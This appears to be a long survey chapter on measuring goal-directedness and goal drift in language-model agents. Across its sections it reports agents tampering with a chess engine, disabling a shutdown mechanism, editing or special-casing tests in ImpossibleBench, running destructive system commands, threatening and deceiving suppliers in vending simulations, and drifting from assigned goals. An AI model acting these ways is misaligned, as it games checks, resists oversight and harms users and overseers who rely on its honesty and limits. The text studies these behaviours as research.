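In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues changed the agent's surroundings while keeping the difficulty the same. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, is an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved one square at a time towards a goal square.

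The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes with no loops, and ran the agent ten times on each. They used a search algorithm to find the optimal moves, meaning those on a shortest route. On average, 97 percent of the agent's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79 percent in the largest. Every move was optimal in empty grids, but only two thirds were in the densest mazes.

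They then rotated and mirrored the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the agent's performance. A system that had learned to go right and down would have done much worse after a rotation, so this is good evidence against such a simple rule.

The agent also reached the goal in all 100 runs when it first had to fetch a key and open a locked door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67 percent of the time.

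Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games. If so, a habit from training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt. The agent reached the goal slightly less often when there was a key, in 71 percent of the two-route grids with one and 76 percent of matching grids without one, but with 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be chance.

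### Comparing moves with the agent's own map

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether an agent pursues a goal. An agent may fail because it acts sensibly on a false belief, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They addressed the first problem by trying to read the agent's beliefs from its internal activity.

The researchers trained a classifier to predict what was in each square of the grid from the network's activity just before it began to reason. The classifier was right for about 70 percent of squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but was less accurate about walls. The researchers used these predictions to build an approximate map of what the agent "believed" at each step, then calculated the best moves on that map.

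On average, 58 percent of the agent's mistakes in the real grid were optimal moves on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure needs to be compared with chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a random mistake would quite often be optimal on a slightly wrong map. The decoded map also predicted the agent's moves a little worse overall than the real grid did.

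The decoded maps explained more of the agent's moves when the researchers accepted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the agent was planning under uncertainty, but accepting more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

Arghal and colleagues used another classifier to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66 percent of the time after the agent had reasoned, compared with 42 percent before. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, when the classifier predicted the next five moves correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. So the network's activity contains some information about several moves ahead. But the researchers had little success in changing the agent's moves by altering this activity, and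 they do not claim to have shown that the agent uses the maps and plans they decoded.

In the reported experiments, the agent could always see the whole grid. In early trials with most of the grid hidden, GPT-OSS-20B walked back and forth and entered dead ends it had already discovered. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking made similar mistakes. Both models reasoned about the next step and largely ignored what they had already done. The researchers left these trials out because they could not tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness.

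### Goals under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

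The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to switch. For example, investors might complain to a low-emissions fund that it was earning too little for their pensions. The drift score compares this run with one without pressure. If an agent puts 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. Since the unpressured run shows that the agent can pick the right stocks, a high score is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

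When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 trading quarters. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, removed most of the drift. The weaker prompt may have left the agents free to consider their investors' wishes, as a human fund manager would.

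In a harder version of the task, the agent had to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not buy the wrong stocks in any of 240 runs, even after up to 64 quarters of seeking profit, which took over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep the polluting stocks they already had than to buy new ones.

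Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the text caused the drift. Most models drifted much less when the profit-seeking phase was replaced with an equally long message that repeated a single token. When the agent's own earlier responses were instead replaced with random strings, drift increased with the number of responses. The researchers concluded that agents drift mainly because they copy earlier patterns in the text, but they called the evidence from this experiment only suggestive.

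The random strings also show that the drift score doesn't distinguish an agent that has lost its goal from one that has adopted another. An agent that copies nonsense cannot make any trades, so it gets the maximum score even though it isn't pursuing the competing goal.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strong prompt and the goal of profit, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

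The researchers then had the same models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions that reasoned at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Results for most models varied a lot between runs. In a related experiment, some models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget.

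This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which a model inherits a record of bad decisions about a heater. Only the recorded behaviour changes, while the goal and the model's skills stay the same. If the model starts making the wrong investments, the record explains them better than a lack of skill does.

In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit. Those two passed if the candidate goal was "make a profit", but failed if it was "do what the system prompt asks". They could also have been copying their earlier decisions without having either goal.

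Menon and colleagues also had models order a queue of emergency patients, with instructions to put insured patients first. Messages and deaths among critically ill patients put pressure on the models. Most models followed the instructions, and nearly all recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing investments. They ran each version only five times. A high drift score here could also mean that a model had treated the sickest patients first, which few people would call just losing track of a goal.

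### When instructions conflict with a model's values

The patient experiment raises the possibility that some drift comes from values a model learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent wrote 12 pieces of software in a row, with a rule to follow in its system prompt. One rule, for example, was to put speed before security, and another was the reverse. The existing code contained comments with arguments for breaking the rule.

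At first, GPT-5 mini always followed the rule favouring speed, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. It was much less likely to break the opposite rule. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 readily abandoned a rule that required them to leave personal data unprotected, but not one that required them to protect it. Grok Code Fast 1 was more likely to give up privacy.

If the agents had only become worse at following rules as the text grew longer, they should have broken both kinds of rule about equally often. Saebo and colleagues also asked another model to judge whether each violation was deliberate. Some violations that occurred without any pressure did not look deliberate, so they may have been failures of skill.

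Even so, the agent may still have been serving its user when it broke the rule. According to the strongest comments, outside auditors had found a critical breach of data protection law. A human programmer who read this would probably stop and ask whether the employer still wanted the rule followed. A tester who proposed the broader goal "do what the company wants" might therefore expect the agent to break the written rule.

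One remedy is to supervise the agent from outside. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes training a separate agent to watch for drift and steer the others back to their goal, without changing the models that do the work. If this combined system passed a persistence test, the result would apply only to the whole system. The models might still drift without the supervisor, just as Flint's ball gets past a barrier only with the robot's help.

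### What agents write about their goals

Arike and colleagues asked models what their goal was at the end of some runs, and models that had drifted more were more likely to describe the wrong one. But Menon and colleagues found that newer models often identified the right goal and still failed to act on it, so a correct answer is weak evidence of persistence.

Plans written during a task have a similar problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini mentioned the winning condition in 58.5 percent of its plans, while Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.1 each did so in at most 3.1 percent of theirs. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the winning condition, compared with 4.1 on other turns.

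This doesn't show that stating the goal helped, because Gemini mentioned the goal most often when it was close to winning. It did so in every plan when it held at least 20 territories, but in only 40 percent of plans when it held fewer than ten. A player with many territories may also find it easier to take more.

### Consistent and random errors

Someone who runs an agent once in each situation can't tell whether a mistake was typical. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

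error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual results differ from that average. The random share of the error is the variance divided by the total error.

In one set of tasks, agents had to repair software, and a series of tests checked each repair. Suppose there are ten tests, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the right result is to pass them all. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, which can be split into a consistent part, (1 − *p*)², and a random part, *p*(1 − *p*). The table compares two agents that each pass half the tests on average.

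| Agent | Error | Consistent part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the same five tests every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test in half of its attempts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should usually make consistent errors, as the first agent did. But the tic-tac-toe table, which has no goal, also makes the same losing moves every time in the reversed game. Random errors count against the idea that one goal and a steady level of skill explain what the agent does, though they are weaker evidence in a lost position, where all the moves may be equally bad.

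Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. A larger share of the models' errors was random on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. These tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as successful, but their errors were more random.

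The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share of the errors stayed level or rose slightly. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function, much like Flint's square-root program. As the networks got larger, their consistent error fell faster than their random error.

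Averaging several answers reduces the random part. If both parts are 0.25, averaging five independent answers leaves the consistent part unchanged and cuts the random part to 0.05, so the random part's share of the total falls from 50 to 17 percent. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts because it can't undo the first.

Hägele and colleagues build on Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who distinguished an AI that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no consistent goal. They conclude that advanced AI systems doing complex tasks are more likely to fail in the second way. They expect accidents rather than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal, though they still worry about systems whose training rewarded the wrong thing.

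The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, and those it makes are almost entirely random. The critic asks why this should reassure anyone that the system won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the research, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. That seems right for the tasks measured, since a tiny bias means the average result is almost exactly what people wanted. But a tiny bias on those tasks doesn't rule out that the system pursues something else in other situations.

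The critique also argues that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. The smaller networks in the step-by-step experiment did badly because they could not follow the program, not because they were pursuing a different goal. This is a serious problem for using the consistent part of the error to measure wrong goals.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while longer arguments can support more of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions rather than the models.

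The research team agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said they had studied only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts. In the revised paper, they call their measure "error-incoherence". A persistence test also needs to establish whether a system's actions serve the same goal in different situations, which repeating one situation can't show.

### Where the results agree and conflict

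| Research | What changes | How it allows for ability |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | The size of the task, with random disruptions | Tests each skill separately |
| Arghal and colleagues | The layout of the grid, with keys that may be useless | Keeps the difficulty the same and decodes the agent's map |
| Arike and colleagues | Outside pressure, and a required change of goal | Compares with a run without pressure |
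| Menon and colleagues | The record of earlier decisions | Uses models that succeed without that record |
| Hägele and colleagues | The length of reasoning or action | Compares attempts at the same task, but does not separate skill from goals |

Everitt and colleagues control best for ability, but their models knew the rules and had no strong reason to pursue any other goal. The goal-drift experiments change the situation more sharply, and the results depend on whether the right action resembles what the agent has just been doing. Several agents withstood 30 quarters of pressure when they could keep repeating their own good decisions, but failed when they had to break with a record of bad decisions.

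All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 long computer tasks and identified the main difficulties as sustaining productive work, preserving progress, and reasoning about individual steps. Long tasks are evidently still hard, but low scores could come from missing skills as well as from drift. Separate skill tests, like those with the blocks, would help distinguish the two.

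The coding results conflict with the prediction that failures in long tasks will mostly be random. GPT-5 mini's error became more consistent as the work continued. It would have been partly random early on, when only some runs broke the rule favouring speed, but it was entirely consistent once all ten did. The results probably conflict with the prediction because comments in the code gave the agent another aim to pursue, while the software repairs in Hägele and colleagues' experiment did not.

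## Language-model agents that are losing or cannot succeed

A chess program in a lost position can only choose another legal move. A language-model agent in trouble usually has more options, such as looking for a way round the problem, asking for help or giving up. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant, and nobody answers the phone. The agent might respond in one of four ways:

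- Persistence by new means: it tries the restaurant's website, then sends an email.
- Mechanical repetition: it rings the same number every minute for the rest of the day.
- Justified stopping: it finds a notice saying that the restaurant has closed for good, and tells the user.
- Collapse: it stops doing anything that could lead to a booking, and perhaps writes long complaints about the phone company instead.

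The user may end up without a table in all four cases, so the outcome doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing the goal.

### Chess against an unbeatable engine

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies and publicises risky behaviour in AI systems, put language models in something close to a lost position in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). It told them to beat a far stronger chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

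With the standard prompt, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet never interfered. DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview sometimes did, and o3 did so more often than o1-preview. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to interfere only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. o3 still interfered when the researchers removed the prompt's suggestion to look around before starting.

If every legal move loses, a player that wants only to win can improve its chances only by changing the game, while a player that wants to win under the rules of chess gains nothing by changing it. The experiment therefore seems to distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same moves in an ordinary game.

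Critics objected that the models may simply have followed their instructions, which were to win rather than to play. The prompt didn't mention a tournament or a test of playing strength, and it didn't clearly rule out changing the game. One critic compared the models to a person locked in a room whose door opens only when a powerful chess engine loses. Few people would call that person a cheat for tampering with the game.

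A Palisade researcher replied that nearly all chess games have well-defined rules, that the models know them, and that most of the models followed them under the same instructions. Others pointed out that people often give agents similar prompts, such as telling them to get failing tests to pass and not to stop until they do. The critic answered that chess always has rules, so their existence doesn't show whether a particular task is a game or a puzzle that involves one.

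The critic's reading does not easily explain why models behaved differently. If the prompt invited interference, the models that kept playing must have failed to recognize this. That might be true of weaker models, but o1 never interfered, even though it came out after o1-preview, which did. Still, two models can interpret an ambiguous prompt differently even if neither has a strong goal of winning.

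If the prompt says to win by legal moves only, a model that is trying to do what the user asks should stop interfering, while one that is trying to win by any means should continue. Palisade suggested adding instructions like this and asking the models how they understood the task. To find out whether losing matters, a tester could also use the same prompt with an opponent the model can beat. If the model still interferes, it isn't reacting to a lost position.

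Whether a model keeps pursuing its task can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In another Palisade experiment, models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism that would have stopped them before they finished a task. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a sentence saying that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried the sentence on other models, and some still resisted. According to a Palisade researcher, both sides of the dispute over these results agree that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general wish to survive.

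### Tests that no honest program can pass

Programming tasks allow a clearer experiment, because researchers can tell the agent what to do when success is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two existing collections, one of short problems and one of repairs to real software projects, and alters the tests that check an agent's code so that the tests contradict the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should turn 2 into 4, an altered test might require 5. In another version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5.

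The researchers told the agents not to change the tests and, in the strictest prompt, to stop and explain if they found a test that contradicted the description. An agent could pass only by violating the description or changing the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. The table shows the cheating rates for tasks with two contradictory tests.

| Task and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
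|---|---|---|
| Short problems, looser prompts | over 85% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strictest prompt | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs, with an option to stop and call a human | 9% | 12% |

A model that aims to pass the tests and one that aims to follow the description would write the same code in an ordinary task, but different code in these tasks. One of the looser prompts asked only for a function that followed the description, yet both models usually wrote code to fit the tests instead. They seem to have a strong habit of treating tests as the real goal. GPT-5 almost entirely stopped doing this on short problems when the prompt told it to, so it was not trying to pass regardless of instructions. But similar instructions had much less effect in the larger projects.

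The last row matters most for a persistence test. In the other conditions, an agent that failed got a report of the failure and another turn, up to ten times. For the last row, Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task at once by submitting a phrase that called for human help, and most of the cheating by the two OpenAI models disappeared. A tester who gives an agent no recognised way to stop may therefore mistake its continued attempts for determination. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated in about half of these tasks when the option was absent.

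Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, although the prompt forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, some of which technically obeyed the ban, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but left the other tricks available.

### Blind goal-directedness

Computer-use agents operate a desktop computer much as a person does, with a mouse and keyboard. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, argue that these agents show "blind goal-directedness", which they define as a bias to pursue goals regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns:

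- A harmless request becomes harmful in context, as when the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file and the file contains a death threat.
- The request leaves out something important. For example, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and one of them deletes everything.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on an ordinary disk.

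The researchers tested nine models and had another language model judge each run. On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8 percent of tasks and fully carried out the undesired actions in 41.3 percent. For tasks with contradictory or impossible goals, the figures were 87.4 and 28.9 percent. Across all tasks, the models' rates of blind goal-directedness ranged from 63.3 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

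The two measures help separate aims from abilities. The small model Llama-3.2-11B set out to do something undesirable in 88.8 percent of tasks but finished in only 17.7 percent. Someone who looked only at completed actions would have rated it the safest of the nine models.

In the partition task, some agents failed to reach their goal through the desktop's menus and switched to powerful system commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start. These agents kept pursuing the goal by new means, but the user would have been much better off if they had stopped. Some agents scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago, which was closer to mechanical repetition.

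"Goal-directedness" is a doubtful name for the behavior in some of the other cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by letting every account on the computer read and change them. An agent with the goal of protecting the files would object. An agent that complies follows the wording of the request but defeats its purpose, so it would fail a test of whether it persists in protecting the files. An agent that switches off a firewall to "enhance" security would fail a similar test.

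Shayegani and colleagues also prompted agents to consider safety and feasibility, or to pause and reflect before acting. Both prompts reduced the problem, but much of it remained. In some runs an agent's actions did not match its reasoning, so a written doubt about a task is not evidence that the agent will stop.

### How simulated businesses failed in 2025

Running a business for months gives an agent many chances to recover from a setback. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models operate a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

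Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it made a profit in only three of those runs, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The trouble usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed that the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they might come later in the day. It told an assistant program to stock the machine, received an error message and concluded that something was seriously wrong. It could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours and trying again.

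What happened next varied from model to model:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the fee to the FBI as a crime. It still had most of its $500, but it answered each reminder to continue by insisting that there was no business left to run.
- o3-mini wrote that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool that would have done so. It couldn't use its tools properly for about 1,300 messages.
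- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing, though the goods had arrived after it last checked. It sent a threat every day, and the deadline for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money.

These agents could all still have succeeded when the trouble began, but they mistakenly believed that they couldn't, or that someone had wronged them. Their first reactions made some sense given those beliefs. Sonnet, for example, thought that ten days without sales would end the run, so looking for technical support was reasonable. But an agent that still wanted to make money would also have checked its stock again, and a tool for that was available throughout.

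One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover after declaring that its business had failed and doing nothing useful for several hundred messages. It began to write a story about an agent that listlessly checks its inbox. While writing, it noticed that a delivery email had come after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales. The agent had been able to run the business all along, and correcting its belief was enough to get it working again.

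Running out of memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could keep notes. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after this memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it did. Across the models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Financial pressure doesn't fully explain these failures either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

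Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives some evidence that danger can make an agent's decisions worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, a long adventure game in which the player's creatures fight others. When its creatures were low on health, the model's reasoning repeatedly returned to the need to heal them or escape, and for long stretches it stopped using a route-finding tool it had relied on before. Healing the team was a sensible aim, so this looks more like a loss of ability than a change of goal. These observations came from play, not a controlled experiment, so a tester could check them by having the agent find the same route with a healthy team and with a weak one.

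### Businesses run by newer models

Models from 2026 are much better at keeping a simulated business going. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the task that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182. The two versions differ in length and scoring, so these sums are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

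Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models also deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. They finished with averages between $9,235 and $14,428, so agents can behave this way even when they aren't losing.

According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the task as a test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible tricks. This was partly right, since the task does include suppliers who cheat or go out of business, but the model placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale prices, made less money and came twelfth.

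Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had five recent models run a larger business, with 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, for 180 simulated days. Each model had three runs, and all 15 ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple program that set stock levels by fixed rules. The model finished with an average of about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for the program and 92,000 to 148,000 for the other models. The program is a device in the sense used for the persistence test, and it beat four of the five models, so good results over a long period are not enough to show that a system has a goal.

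Most of the failures that Shi and colleagues describe involve repetition. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although some of them had not sold at all. It ordered another 80 units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four machines four units each of a product when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake that day, then made the same four requests five days later and corrected them again. The corrections show that it was not blindly following a rule, but it did not learn from its first mistake.

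### Telling the responses apart

A tester can look at what an agent does immediately after a failure. The tester can also repair the problem partway through the task, tell the agent, and see whether its behaviour changes.

| Response | What the agent does after a failure | What it does once the problem is repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence by new means | Tries different actions that could reach the goal | Goes back to the ordinary method if that is easier |
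| Mechanical repetition | Repeats an action with no reason to expect a new result | Carries on as before, and may succeed by luck |
| Justified stopping | Stops, for a reason that fits the evidence | Starts again |
| Collapse | Does nothing, or nothing that could reach the goal | Still does nothing useful |

Besides counting repeated actions, a tester has to consider whether anything relevant could have changed between attempts before calling the repetition mechanical. In *Vending-Bench*, the best response to a failed attempt to stock the machine was to repeat the instruction later, because the goods were on their way. Kimi K3 did something similar in *AutoVend* when the warehouse rejected 49 requests and it waited for an order in transit.

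New actions can mislead in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept trying new things before and after it closed its business, but emailing the FBI could not have helped it sell drinks. A tester could have told it that the goods were now in stock. If it had then resumed selling, its false belief would have been the main problem. If it had still insisted that the business was dead, "collapse" would have been the right description.

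To check whether stopping is justified, the tester can pair each impossible task with a similar possible one. An agent that stops only on the impossible task is responding to the impossibility rather than giving up whenever work gets hard. In *ImpossibleBench*, the option to call a human only slightly reduced performance on the original, possible tasks, which suggests that the OpenAI models usually stopped for a good reason.

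### When stopping serves the goal better

Even an agent that cares about nothing but finishing its task should sometimes stop. Suppose nine tasks in ten are possible, and each new attempt at a possible task succeeds half the time. After *n* failures, the probability that the task is possible is:

*P*(possible | *n* failures) = 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1)

This is 22 percent after five failures and 12 percent after six. If success adds 10 points and each attempt subtracts 1, a sixth attempt is just worth making, with an 11 percent chance of success, but a seventh, with a 6 percent chance, is not. An agent that makes ten attempts is more persistent than one that stops after six, but serves the goal less well. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is really different. An agent that repeats the same attempt in the same circumstances should expect the same failure, and has even less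 reason to continue.

An agent's attempts to succeed can harm other things the user values. An agent that damages a disk while trying to create an impossible partition has done much worse than waste time. Deceiving a supplier or rewriting a test is also harmful, unless the user would accept it in return for success. A tester who takes the candidate goal to be "make money" or "pass the tests" will score these actions as persistence, while one who takes it to be "do what the user would want" will expect the agent to stop and ask.

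The best choice may even be to do very little. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI models start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. One business, which offered same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first with an average loss of $89, having spent only $65 per business on advertising.

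If Astra had judged that more advertising would lose more money, spending little was a good way to pursue profit, but it would have behaved much the same if it had hardly been trying. A tester could distinguish the two by offering it a clear, reliable profit, such as an order from a customer who has already agreed to pay, and seeing whether it took the order.
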